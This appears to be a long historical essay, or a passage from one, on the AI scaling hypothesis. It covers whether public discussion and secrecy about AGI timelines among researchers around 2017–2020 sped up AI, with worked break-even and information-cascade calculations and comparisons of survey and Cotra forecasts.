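A critic of Branwen's argument thought that believing in scaling made only a small difference. Companies could notice that larger models worked better without believing that scale leads to AGI. Nvidia had trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft had trained one of 17 billion, apparently to test some software. The critic expected others to reach OpenAI's position one paper at a time, at most "a handful of years" later. Branwen replied that a handful of years could decide who got there first, and that for people who expected AGI soon, it was a large part of the time remaining.

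Model sizes give a rough idea of how far ahead OpenAI was. Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Microsoft's model a year later, the record rose from 1.5 billion parameters to 17 billion, about elevenfold. At that pace another company would have matched GPT-3's 175 billion by early 2021, less than a year after OpenAI. The first models of about 200 billion parameters came from Huawei and Naver in April and May 2021, when both companies could already read OpenAI's paper. Without GPT-3 as an example they would probably have taken longer. OpenAI's conviction about scaling may therefore have brought models of this size forward by a year or two, and a blog post would be responsible for that only to the extent that it had caused the conviction.

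### A break-even calculation

The size of the possible harm is easier to discuss with numbers, even invented ones. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the scaling hypothesis is true, a 10 per cent chance that a post persuades somebody who can influence a laboratory's budget, and a 20 per cent chance that the laboratory then moves sooner than it would have anyway. Multiplied together, these give a 1 per cent chance that the post speeds up AGI. If it does so by six months, the expected cost is:

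0.01 × 182.5 days ≈ 1.8 days

A safety benefit worth more than 1.8 days of the whole field's work would justify the post. If AGI is otherwise 15 years away, the post must make safety research more productive by this fraction over the whole period:

(0.01 × 0.5 years) / 15 years ≈ 0.033 per cent

In a field of 200 equally productive researchers, a post that moved one of them from useless to useful work would raise output by about 0.5 per cent, fifteen times the increase needed. But this result depends heavily on the inputs.

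| Chance of speeding up AGI | Time lost if it happens | Expected cost | Gain in safety work needed over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 months | 0.2 days | 0.003% |
| 1% | 6 months | 1.8 days | 0.033% |
| 1% | 2 years | 7.3 days | 0.13% |
| 10% | 6 months | 18 days | 0.33% |
| 10% | 2 years | 73 days | 1.3% |

If AGI is only five years away, each figure in the last column triples. The benefit is uncertain too. If a post has only a 5 per cent chance of making the field 1 per cent more productive for 15 years, its expected benefit is about 2.7 days. That outweighs the loss in the second row, but not the loss in the third.

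Treating every day as equal also understates the harm. If AGI comes six months early, safety researchers lose the last six months, when there would be more of them and they could study systems close to AGI. If a day in that period is worth ten average days, losing 1.8 of them does as much harm as losing 18 average days. A post that brings in another competitor may also make it harder for the leading developers to slow down, which is harmful even if AGI arrives on the same date.

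Some people on the forum thought faster scaling could be good for safety. They reasoned that if laboratories spend as much as they can on computing now, they have less room for a sudden jump later, so progress will be smoother. Another reader objected that the laboratories might reach AGI during the faster period. Early scaling helps in this way only if returns diminish before AGI.

If one post sped up AI by 1.8 days, a hundred posts would speed it up by less than half a year, because a laboratory can only be persuaded once. The tenth good essay on scaling therefore adds less harm than the first. It probably adds less benefit too, since most safety researchers who were open to the argument will have read an earlier essay.

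If the figures in the first two rows are right, staying silent was a mistake unless a post was almost useless for safety. Supporters of silence have to argue for figures closer to those in the last two rows, where a single post had perhaps a one in ten chance of changing a laboratory's plans. That chance is plausible for a private result or a memo by a respected researcher, but hardly for an ordinary forum post.

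### Whether the talk sped up AI

The people who led OpenAI's work on scaling do not seem to have needed the forums to persuade them. In December 2014, a year before OpenAI existed, Sutskever told the field's main conference that a very big network trained on a very big data set was guaranteed to succeed. He was talking about particular tasks such as translation, not AGI, but his audience included many of the people most able to act on the idea. Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project, has said in interviews that he noticed the pattern while working on speech recognition at Baidu in 2014 and 2015. This is a later recollection, but it fits with Baidu's 2017 study.

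In the recorded cases, ideas mostly moved from the laboratories to the forums. For example, Karnofsky's 2016 forecast drew on Amodei's views, and forum readers learned of the compute trend from OpenAI. Influence in the other direction is possible, since Christiano and Cotra commented on drafts of the scaling-laws paper, but OpenAI had already begun that work.

A post's effect also depends on how close other people are to the same idea. In a later LessWrong debate about information hazards, commenters compared two inventions at Bell Labs. Several groups were close to the transistor, and its inventors worried that somebody would beat them to the patent. One commenter argued that Claude Shannon's theory of information surprised almost everyone and might otherwise have taken many more years. Scaling looks more like the transistor, because Baidu and OpenAI found similar regularities within a little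 over two years of each other. Unlike the groups working on the transistor, though, most of the possible competitors in scaling did not know they were in a race.

The best evidence that talk sped up AI concerns warnings about AGI rather than discussion of scaling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, these warnings helped create the two laboratories that could best test the scaling hypothesis, a much larger effect than a post about network size could plausibly have had. Altman was writing in hindsight, and he may have enjoyed crediting a critic of his company. Still, people who worried only about technical arguments may have overlooked the posts that did more to speed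 up AI.

Other laboratories were slow to follow GPT-3, so it is hard to believe that earlier forum posts had influenced them. If a working model with 175 billion parameters did not convince their leaders, an argument based on the number of synapses in the brain was unlikely to. But their scepticism meant there were still people to persuade, so the fear that discussing scaling would speed up AI was not obviously out of date in 2020.

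By mid-2022, Branwen thought that DeepMind and Google had moved "enormously" towards scaling. DeepMind had changed fairly quickly, judging by when it apparently began work on its large language model Gopher, and Google somewhat later. He thought Meta was adopting it only grudgingly, because it needed results worth publishing. He attributed the change to the success of large models and did not credit his own essay, although he had reason to.

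Some months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a LessWrong user wrote that scaling had remained a secret until then, although the proof was public, and that it took ChatGPT to convince Meta's AI researchers. The user also reported alarmed meetings inside the company, but gave no source. The user had previously told people not to work on AI at all, since any impressive project might convince more people that scaling worked. Now that the secret was out, they thought it worth trying to steer the technology. But Google and DeepMind had already published models larger than GPT-3 by the spring of 2022, so scaling was no secret among the richest laboratories when ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT did more to persuade investors, governments and companies that had been waiting.

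Some LessWrong users held OpenAI responsible for speeding up AI. One argued that by publishing its scaling laws and describing its GPT models, OpenAI had encouraged other organisations to build similar systems and attracted investment by showing that there was money to be made. The commenter accepted that this would have happened eventually, but thought OpenAI had made it happen sooner. Another user replied that openness could slow a race. A laboratory that can see its rivals' work and knows it can catch up within months has less reason to rush, the user said, much as arms-control treaties depend on each side being able to inspect the other. The first commenter answered that the leading laboratories could share results with each other without publishing them.

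The case that OpenAI's publications sped up AI is stronger than the case that the forums did. Anyone who read its papers in 2020 could use the equations, the size of the model, the amount of compute and the test results to estimate what a similar project would cost. By contrast, Cannell's 2015 post gave readers an argument about the brain and an estimate that someone might need 1,000 graphics processors.

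## What was kept private and how it spread

Someone who expects AGI soon can hide the forecast, or state it and hide the reasons. People can easily adopt a forecast without knowing the reasons for it, so only hiding the forecast itself keeps others from copying it. Most accounts of reticence from before GPT-3 are about timelines, and hardly any mention scaling.

### Research that MIRI kept private

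In the best-documented case, MIRI publicly announced in April 2017, in *2017 Updates and Strategy*, that it would keep a new line of exploratory research private until at least late that year. It did not want to shorten timelines to AGI even slightly, or to make its researchers weigh the dangers of every new result. Nate Soares later gave much the same reasons for MIRI's broader nondisclosure policy. MIRI also recommended that other groups usually keep a result private if they were unsure whether it would hasten AGI.

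The announcement came nineteen months before the one by Soares, and it supports Jessica Taylor's recollection of when projects became secret. MIRI was withholding research results, but it still shared its forecast. In the same update, it said that its senior staff now thought short timelines more likely than they had the previous August, though it indicated only vaguely how much more likely. The staff disagreed among themselves, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035.

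### The hush about timelines

In December 2019 a LessWrong commenter, apparently Ben Pace, who helped to run the site, recalled "something of a hush" about timelines among people who worked on risks to humanity's survival. He said it began around January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with those risks, held its second AI conference. In his experience, well-informed people explicitly advised others not to share information about timelines. He had in mind people at Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, who let him know that they were very worried but rarely explained why.

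Pace wrote within three years of the events and before GPT-3, so the later success of language models can't have influenced his memory. But he didn't name anyone who had given this advice, and he didn't mention scaling.

He was answering a reader who had heard from at least two sources that the leaders of MIRI and the closely linked Center for Applied Rationality were confident that AGI would come very soon and probably end in disaster. One source was an anonymous post, which claimed that MIRI's leaders had got their short timelines from Dario Amodei. Pace had heard a similar rumour from machine learning people who were at the 2017 conference, who said that Amodei talked a lot about short timelines there and frightened everyone, including MIRI. He had never heard it from anyone at MIRI. Another participant said that the idea of MIRI deferring to Amodei was "not even remotely reasonable",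 and someone who had lived with Amodei said that the post misrepresented his motives. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence for the rumour.

Pace, Rob Bensinger of MIRI and others also pointed out how much MIRI had said in public. In March 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years. In October 2017 he published a long essay arguing that AGI might still look decades away shortly before it arrived. He had admitted losing money by betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. In 2018 MIRI wrote that many of its staff considered short timelines at least plausible, though they disagreed among themselves. One participant had privately asked Soares about his timelines a month earlier and heard the same arguments that Yudkowsky's published essay made.

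All this is good evidence that MIRI was not hiding the belief that AGI might be near. But the reader who had asked the question had already seen these statements, and wanted to know why the private reports sounded so different. MIRI's leaders may have been more confident than they were willing to say in public. Or they may have said much the same thing in private, and people may have dropped the qualifications as they repeated it.

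Taylor gave a more specific account in *The AI Timelines Scam*, posted in July 2019. She wrote that a well-regarded person in AI risk had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, because AGI might arrive sooner if people thought them through. Her 2021 post mentioned an estimate of the date instead of the arguments, so the two posts may describe the same conversation or different ones. Either way, the 2019 account predates GPT-3, so she was not reinterpreting an old conversation in light of it.

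In 2019 Taylor thought that the technical arguments for early AGI had no merit, and that she had little to add to the psychologist Gary Marcus's criticisms of deep learning. If she already held this view when the person discouraged her from writing her post, it would have argued that AGI was probably far away. Fear of speeding up AI could evidently keep sceptics quiet too, at least when answering them properly would have meant discussing how someone might build AGI.

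### A confidential talk in 2018

The clearest report of people hiding a forecast because of its effect on others, and one of the latest, comes from a December 2025 LessWrong thread mainly about Open Philanthropy's past forecasts. A commenter recalled attending a private talk in 2018 and said the hosts were roughly two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that the audience keep this confidential. They feared that openness would lead others to conclude that AI was important to get into, without also concluding that it was dangerous.

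The hosts kept their conclusion from the public, and presumably their reasons too. The commenter thought this sort of confidentiality significantly affected what Open Philanthropy believed and signalled at the time. But this is one person's memory after seven years, and the commenter would not name the hosts or give details because the event was confidential. We therefore don't know how short the timelines were or whether scaling had anything to do with them. Karnofsky had already said publicly in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10 per cent, so the hosts were probably considering something more dramatic.

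Slow publication can also be mistaken for secrecy. Another participant in the thread had worked on a later Open Philanthropy report about how quickly AI might advance, which came out only after ChatGPT. This participant said that the report's basic model had existed since December 2021, and that its author had spent the following year improving it and collecting comments.

### Amodei's memo

Of the known private documents, Amodei's memo comes closest to the scaling hypothesis. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, asked him in early 2026 what the hypothesis now amounted to. Amodei replied that he still believed what he had written in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its main claim was that clever techniques matter very little compared with a few basic inputs, of which he thought he had listed seven:

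- the amount of computing power
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep driving improvement as the system grows, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
- two further conditions that keep the arithmetic stable during training

The memo was not specifically about language models. Researchers at the time were also scaling up game-playing programs, working on robots, and treating reasoning as a separate problem.

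His dates are slightly inconsistent. He dates the memo to 2017, but he told Patel that GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's series, had just come out when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have been thinking of an early version he had seen inside the company, or he may have misremembered the year. He also said that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he thought it had about a 50% chance of leading where he hoped, which was much higher than other people supposed. In the earlier interview, Patel had introduced him as one of very few people who had seen scaling coming for years. That is fair if it means he took the idea seriously, but by his own account he was still unsure of it in 2019.

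When he described the memo, Amodei did not say why he had never published it, and he seems not to have explained this publicly elsewhere. He may have written it only to persuade his colleagues at OpenAI, or the company may have had commercial reasons to keep a research strategy to itself. He was probably not trying to avoid speeding up AI by hiding the importance of scale, because he published much of the evidence for it. His and Hernandez's figures on compute came out in May 2018, and he co-wrote the scaling-laws paper, which came out in January 2020.

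### Comments on private drafts

Much of the discussion that stayed private was not deliberately kept secret. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing LessWrong contributor, wrote in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* that he often saw ten times as many comments on a private draft about AI safety as on a typical Alignment Forum post. Some came from people who almost never wrote on public forums. Authors used only some of these comments, so readers of the finished article never saw many of the arguments and objections.

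The people who answered him gave mostly ordinary reasons. Commenters could attach a remark to a particular line, and being invited made them feel their help was wanted. One person said public comments took three to five times longer than private ones because they needed polishing, and often gave up on them. Others didn't want an offhand remark attributed to their employer or used against them years later. An author explained that in private he could choose the best critics and make his mistakes in front of fewer people. A member of the LessWrong team mentioned information hazards and partly secret information, but thought a general sense of trust mattered more than secrecy for many documents.

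The practice still divided insiders from outsiders. Dai had gained access to a couple of important drafts, still unpublished, only because he found out about them by accident and asked for an invitation. He worried that nobody would invite him again if he made a foolish comment. Others argued that drafts needed a stage of private criticism, and that authors would notice newcomers' good comments on the public site and eventually invite them. People who relied on the public forums could not easily tell whether a conclusion had been tested against many objections or none.

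### How a belief spreads without its reasons

Pace worried more about people hiding their reasons while their conclusion was visible than about secrecy in general. He suspected that many people believed in short timelines because they had seen respected figures get scared, just as most animals in a herd run from a jaguar that only a few have seen. He had noticed something similar at unfamiliar train stations, where he sometimes guessed which way to walk, set off confidently, and found everyone following him.

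This is an information cascade, in which people copy the apparent beliefs of others, so agreement grows without new evidence. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be near or far, and each person gets a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. They then take turns announcing "near" or "far". Each person hears the earlier announcements but not the hints behind them, and follows their own hint if the evidence is evenly balanced.

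If the first two people both say "near", the third can work out that both had hints in that direction. Suppose the third person's own hint is "far". A hint for "near" multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and a hint for "far" multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, so the odds of "near" are:

(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 2.33

These odds equal a probability of 70 per cent, so the third person should say "near" despite their own hint. But they would have said "near" with either hint, so the fourth person learns nothing from their answer and is in the same position. A hundred people can end up agreeing because of the first two hints alone, which justify a probability of only 84 per cent.

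The group can also get stuck on the wrong answer. The first two hints are both wrong 9 per cent of the time and both right 49 per cent of the time. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. The chance of a mistaken cascade is therefore:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16 per cent

If twenty-one people showed one another their hints and followed the majority, they would be wrong 2.6 per cent of the time. In this example, keeping the hints secret makes a shared mistake six times as likely.

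Unlike the people in the example, real forecasters can announce probabilities. After two hints for "near", someone whose own hint is "far" would say 70 per cent, and someone whose hint is "near" would say 93 per cent. Listeners could work out the hint from the number, and the cascade would stop. Even a number without any explanation would therefore have helped, provided people gave their honest estimate, while a rumour that somebody important was very worried was about the least useful thing to pass on.

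Forecasters also differ in how much they know. If a laboratory researcher's hint is right 90 per cent of the time, an outsider with a contrary hint should still give "near" a probability of 79 per cent. Pace accepted that it is often rational to follow people one trusts. But two leaders who have both talked to the same researcher may have only one hint between them, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it is in the example. The example also leaves out public evidence, such as AlphaGo and GPT-2, which everyone could see for themselves.

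A cascade also requires people to see that others hold the belief. If the hosts of the 2018 talk kept their forecast confidential, they could have influenced the people in the room, but not readers who never heard it.

Pace had two examples of people deferring on timelines. About two years earlier, his colleague Raymond Arnold had written that everyone's timelines should probably be shorter, and much of his confidence came from trusting someone closer to the research. Another user took short timelines seriously without ever having worked them out in an explicit model. These examples make a cascade plausible, but they don't show how many people were copying and how many had thought about AlphaGo for themselves and reached the same conclusion. AI researchers may equally have been copying eminent colleagues who said AGI was far away.

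### Taylor's charge and the replies

Pace thought the people keeping secrets had probably not considered the disadvantages carefully enough. Taylor suspected deception. Her 2019 post described an AI organisation, which she didn't name, that claimed AGI was probably coming within 20 years. It kept many of its reasons secret, saying they would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

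Taylor argued that predicting AGI soon is a good way to raise money. Her example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and by her account the European Union gave it 1.3 billion euros. Fear of a rival can also bring in money. When Japan announced an ambitious AI project in 1982, American computer scientists warned that Japan might overtake them, and some of them later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to win government funding. Taylor thought that most people who predicted early AGI were deceiving themselves in a way that suited them, not consciously lying.

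Scott Alexander objected to calling honest but biased reasoning a "lie" or a "scam". He added that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits, so technology companies' incentives had little to do with their arguments. He mainly argued that someone could write an equally convincing essay about the pressures towards long timelines. He thought an argument that people could make whether or not its conclusion was true should not change anyone's mind, and he suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Taylor replied that a court doesn't dismiss a case because somebody could have argued the opposite, and that she didn't think she could write an equally good essay about the other side.

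Another reader noted that non-profits and universities are in the business of giving advice, so they have more to gain than companies from claiming that a new technology is extremely dangerous. A different reader thought that AI researchers were under pressure to give long timelines, which seemed sober and scientific. Many researchers remembered earlier collapses in funding after exaggerated promises and did not want to cause another. This reader could point to Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Brooks, who had all said publicly that AGI was far away.

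Alexander was right that Taylor had not shown which pressure was stronger, but his principle also supports her complaint about secret reasons. Suppose an organisation would claim to have good secret reasons 90 per cent of the time if it had them, and 60 per cent of the time if it merely needed funding or had fooled itself. The claim multiplies the odds that the reasons are good by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A reader who began at 50 per cent should move only to 60, even if nobody is lying. If the organisation published the reasons, the reader might move much further in either direction.

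Her charge about fundraising requires people to have advertised the conclusion while hiding the reasons. MIRI told its supporters that its timelines had become shorter while it kept research private, so the charge could apply to it. But an organisation trying to frighten donors would probably not have stressed how much its staff disagreed. The hosts of the 2018 talk kept their forecast confidential, so they can't have been using it to appeal to the general public, though they might still have impressed a few rich donors in private.

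One commenter noticed that silence could also distort the debate in Taylor's favour, because people who fear that their arguments are dangerous can't answer a sceptic properly. The commenter imagined someone writing that biological weapons are hard to use, while an expert who knows otherwise says nothing because a correction would amount to instructions. Readers would see a confident argument with no reply and might think it unanswerable. They could draw the same conclusion about the case for long timelines if they wondered why nobody had refuted it.

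Some people were willing to argue about specifics. Taylor estimated in a draft that there was a 99 per cent chance that training a human-level AI would take over 10,000 times as many lifetimes of experience as DeepMind's AlphaZero had needed games of Go. A commenter, apparently Paul Christiano, publicly replied that her figure seemed to be a guess. He put the chance at about 50 per cent, and gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that the AI would need many fewer lifetimes than AlphaZero had needed games. How much training AGI would require is close to the central question about scaling.

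Six years later, a commenter who had defended the cautious view in 2019 wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact and that its promoters had been right about the direction. AI's progress since 2019 weakens Taylor's claim that people were being duped into expecting AGI soon. But it doesn't show that anyone's secret reasons were good, because people can make correct predictions for bad reasons, and readers in 2019 had no way to examine the secret ones.

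### Other motives for silence

Fear of speeding up AI was one of several motives, and people did not always give it.

| Case | Who reported it, and when | What was withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's exploratory research, 2017 | MIRI, April 2017 | Research results | Speeding up AGI, and researchers' attention |
| Hush about timelines, from about 2017 | Apparently Pace, December 2019 | Mainly the reasons | Unclear |
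| Taylor's unwritten post, before July 2019 | Taylor, 2019 and 2021 | An estimate, the arguments, or both | Speeding up AGI |
| Private talk, 2018 | Someone who attended, December 2025 | The conclusion and presumably the reasons | Attracting people who would ignore the risk |
| Comments on drafts, 2019 | Dai and others, 2019 | Arguments and objections | Mostly trust, privacy and convenience |
| Amodei's memo, 2017 or 2018 | Amodei, 2026 | The conclusion and the reasons | None |

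Employers require some silence regardless of what their staff believe. Pace had heard that DeepMind made all visitors to its offices sign non-disclosure agreements, and that employees needed permission to publish any blog post about AI. He guessed that such rules accounted for a substantial part of the secrecy about timelines, though he wasn't sure. An employee might follow such a rule out of concern for safety, fear of losing their job, or neither.

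Embarrassment could stop people from taking their own beliefs seriously. One LessWrong user, writing years after GPT-3, recalled that in 2016 he would have given roughly a 20 per cent chance of reaching AGI just by scaling up deep learning, without major new algorithms. Academic peers had put a lot of social pressure on him over even that estimate, and over taking AGI seriously at all. He thought the pressure had made it harder to feel what his beliefs implied and had delayed his move into full-time safety work. This is a rare account of social pressure against the scaling hypothesis itself, though it depends entirely on his memory. He also expected AGI to come after 2035, partly because he thought it would need far more compute, so he might not have said it was close even without the pressure.

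Yudkowsky had described a similar problem in his October 2017 essay, using a psychology experiment in which smoke seeps into a room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent for those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that people hesitate even when they can see the smoke because they are afraid of looking foolish. In a profession where respected colleagues seem calm about AGI, many people could be privately worried and each think they were the only one.

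Others said little because they were sure of little, or because explaining their views would have taken too long. When asked in 2016 for a specific year, Yudkowsky said that he didn't know and that nobody else did either. The writer of a newsletter on AI safety agreed with Taylor that incentives distort timelines, but then did what she had criticised, saying that he put significant probability on short timelines without explaining why. His reasons were complicated and he didn't think he could convey them in a few words, but to an outsider this looks the same as withholding a dangerous idea.

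People's explanations for keeping quiet may also be incomplete. The MIRI employee who had defended reticence in reply to Taylor asked readers to imagine someone with five reasons for keeping a discussion private, only three of which were easy to state. Listeners who heard those three would think they had the whole explanation. As an example of a reason that is hard to state, the employee described a student who hides unpopular opinions to protect a hoped-for career advising governments. A student who admitted this under their own name would be telling future employers they had something to hide. Concern for humanity's safety is much easier to admit to, so it may be over-represented among the reasons people gave.

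## Effects on the community's forecasts

If people who expected AGI soon kept quiet, public forecasts should have given later dates than insiders' private ones, or been less well argued. Few private forecasts from before GPT-3 have become public, but one set from 2017 has, and we can compare it with a public series that starts with LessWrong's reader surveys.

### What readers and experts expected

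Respondents to LessWrong's surveys estimated the year of the singularity, the point at which AI smarter than people begins to transform the world at a runaway pace. Most people would expect that to come later than AGI. In 2009, fewer than 200 readers took the survey and the median answer was 2067. In 2011, 1,090 people responded and the median was 2080, with a quarter of the answers at 2050 or earlier and a quarter at 2150 or later. In 2013, 1,195 of the 1,636 respondents answered the question, and the median was about 2089 after the organisers removed past dates and answers such as long strings of nines.

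The wording of the 2011 question made it hard to answer for anyone with serious doubts about the singularity. Leaving it blank would count as a belief that the singularity would never happen. In one extreme case, a reader thought there was a 52 per cent chance of it ever happening, with half of that chance in the next thousand years. Taken literally, the question required this reader to answer about 7000 AD, when the probability that it had happened would pass 50 per cent. But if the singularity did happen, the reader thought it as likely to come before 3011 as after.

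Reticence is a poor explanation for these late dates. The surveys were anonymous, and according to the earliest account, people began keeping quiet about timelines in 2017. Only 47 respondents to the 2013 survey worked in AI, so few can have had inside knowledge to hide. Shane Legg had also given a short forecast publicly, telling LessWrong in 2011 that he gave AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028. The median forecast moved 22 years later between 2009 and 2013, while deep learning was starting to win contests.

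Experts gave earlier dates, though for a different event. The organisers of a 2011 Future of Humanity Institute conference asked participants to name the years by which human-level machine intelligence had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150, according to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists seven such surveys with medians between 2035 and 2050, but several probably drew too many people optimistic about AI.

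A larger survey of machine learning researchers in 2016 produced later dates. AI Impacts' *some survey results* gives a median of 2057 for the question most like the earlier ones. Other wordings gave medians from 2056 to at least 2106. Changing the wording could therefore move the median by at least fifty years, a larger effect than anyone claims for researchers' silence about scaling.

### Eight private forecasts from 2017

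The philosopher Toby Ord ran an exercise in 2017 with well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, though not Bostrom. Each drew a curve showing how likely AGI was to have arrived by each year, without seeing the others' curves. The medians of the curves were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord published them in December 2025, in reply to Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*.

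The median of these forecasts is 2034, and removing any one person's forecast doesn't change it. That is 23 years earlier than the 2057 that AI researchers had given a year before. This private forecast, written down at the time, was also much earlier than the public ones.

This doesn't prove that anyone was hiding it. People who join an institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI are more likely than most to expect such AI soon, and an internal exercise may go unpublished because nobody writes it up.

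William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled in the same discussion a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", which began when a couple of leading machine learning safety researchers argued that AGI might be five years away. He credited them with promoting a "scaling-first worldview", and thought they were broadly right about how AI would develop but expected AGI far too early. Many others, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

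MacAskill's account is one of very few that connect the private alarm of 2017 with scaling. It fits Ben Pace's memory of when people went quiet, and the rumours about Dario Amodei, although MacAskill named nobody. He was looking back over eight years, so he may have been describing the old argument in newer terms. His memory for figures was good but not perfect, as he put Ord's median at 15 years and Ord's record has 17.

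MIRI's public statement of April 2017 looks better when compared with these numbers. It said that staff had moved towards earlier dates but still gave a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035. A group whose median estimate was 2034 could have said nearly the same. MIRI seems never to have published the individual estimates, so nobody can score them. The statement was vague, but there is no sign that it made MIRI's timelines look longer than they were.

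| Forecast | People | Event | Median | How they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong survey, 2009 | Under 200 | Singularity | 2067 | Anonymously |
| LessWrong survey, 2011 | 1,090 in the whole survey | Singularity | 2080 | Anonymously |
| LessWrong survey, 2013 | Up to 1,195 | Singularity | 2089 | Anonymously |
| Future of Humanity Institute staff, 2017 | 8 | AGI | 2034 | Privately |
| Cotra's report, 2020 | 1 | Transformative AI | About 2050 | In public, with reasons |

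### Cotra's report

In August 2020, three months after GPT-3, LessWrong users posted probability distributions for the arrival of human-level AGI in a thread and discussed one another's reasons. Only people willing to publish a forecast took part, so the thread doesn't show what those who stayed silent believed. A month later Ajeya Cotra posted a draft of a much more detailed forecast she had written for Open Philanthropy.

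Cotra was forecasting what Karnofsky had called transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She took this to mean a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30. At that rate the world economy would more than double in four years.

She began with how much compute it would take to train such a system using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she made six estimates based on biology and existing neural networks. Three assumed a network that does roughly as much computing as a brain, but differed in its "horizon", the time the system must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. With a longer horizon, each piece of feedback takes more compute. Another estimate took the number of parameters from the size of the human genome, and the largest counted all the computing done by animal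 brains since neurons evolved.

| Basis of the estimate | Median compute needed in 2020, in FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3's training | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning | 10²⁸ | 3 × 10⁴ | 3.5 years |
| Network with a short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 years |
| Size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10¹⁰ | 3 years |
| Network with a medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10¹¹ | 2 years |
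| Network with a long horizon | 10³⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2 years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2 years |

The last column reflects better algorithms. Cotra based it partly on a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI and capped the total gain. She then projected how much compute a developer could afford as chips got cheaper and budgets grew, and looked for the year when that amount would reach the amount required.

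Take the short horizon and the year 2035. Fifteen years allow five halvings, so the requirement is:

10³¹ / 2⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP

This is a million times the compute used to train GPT-3, so affordable compute would have to grow tenfold every two and a half years to reach it by 2035. With the long horizon, the requirement in 2035 would still be nearly two million times that amount.

Combining all six estimates, Cotra put the chance that somebody could afford to train transformative AI at about 10 per cent by 2032, 17 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2053 and 78 per cent by 2100. The training itself might happen some years after it became affordable. Her own overall view was similar, with a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

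Cotra's lifetime estimate shows how far she had moved from the early case for scaling. Its median is ten thousand times the 10²⁴ operations that a brain might perform in thirty years, and the medians in the other rows are higher still. Jacob Cannell's rough condition for AGI was matching the brain's computing power, but Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates under which that would be far from enough.

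Her spreadsheet let critics see where they disagreed with her. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, recalled changing each input to what he thought correct and getting a median of about 2030. He thought she had set the compute requirement much too high. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, people were choosing their inputs to match an intuition. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

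Yudkowsky is right that the model could not establish the date. But readers could use one column of its spreadsheet to see why Cotra's forecast of 2050 differed from Kokotajlo's of 2030, something they could not do with the rumours of 2017.

### Two effects of silence

Kokotajlo made the most direct claim that reticence had distorted public timelines. Some time after Cotra's report, he wrote in a LessWrong discussion that people who expected AGI within 15 years often didn't say so in public, and that those who did were deliberately evasive about their arguments, which they regarded as information hazards. He added that the wider public thought short timelines crazier than long ones. He thought both factors made publicly stated forecasts later than people's actual expectations.

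Kokotajlo had described timelines of more than 20 years as "long", as though shorter ones were normal, when surveys of experts and the most thorough public investigation pointed to later dates. The person he was arguing with knew of almost no solid public defence of shorter timelines, and feared that belief in them was spreading through an information cascade.

Both effects could occur together. The hidden forecasts mostly give early dates, so leaving them out makes the visible average later, while copying can spread early dates as easily as late ones.

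Ord's eight forecasts give an idea of the size of the first effect. In 2017 only one of the eight people had a median less than 15 years away. If that person had said nothing, the middle forecast would still have been 2034. If the person who said 2032 had also said nothing, the middle forecast would have been 2034.5, and the mean would have moved from about 2041 to 2045. The middle forecast would have passed 2050 only if five of the six people with dates of 2035 or earlier had stayed silent. Silence from people with very short timelines therefore changes a median little unless people with moderately short timelines also stay silent.

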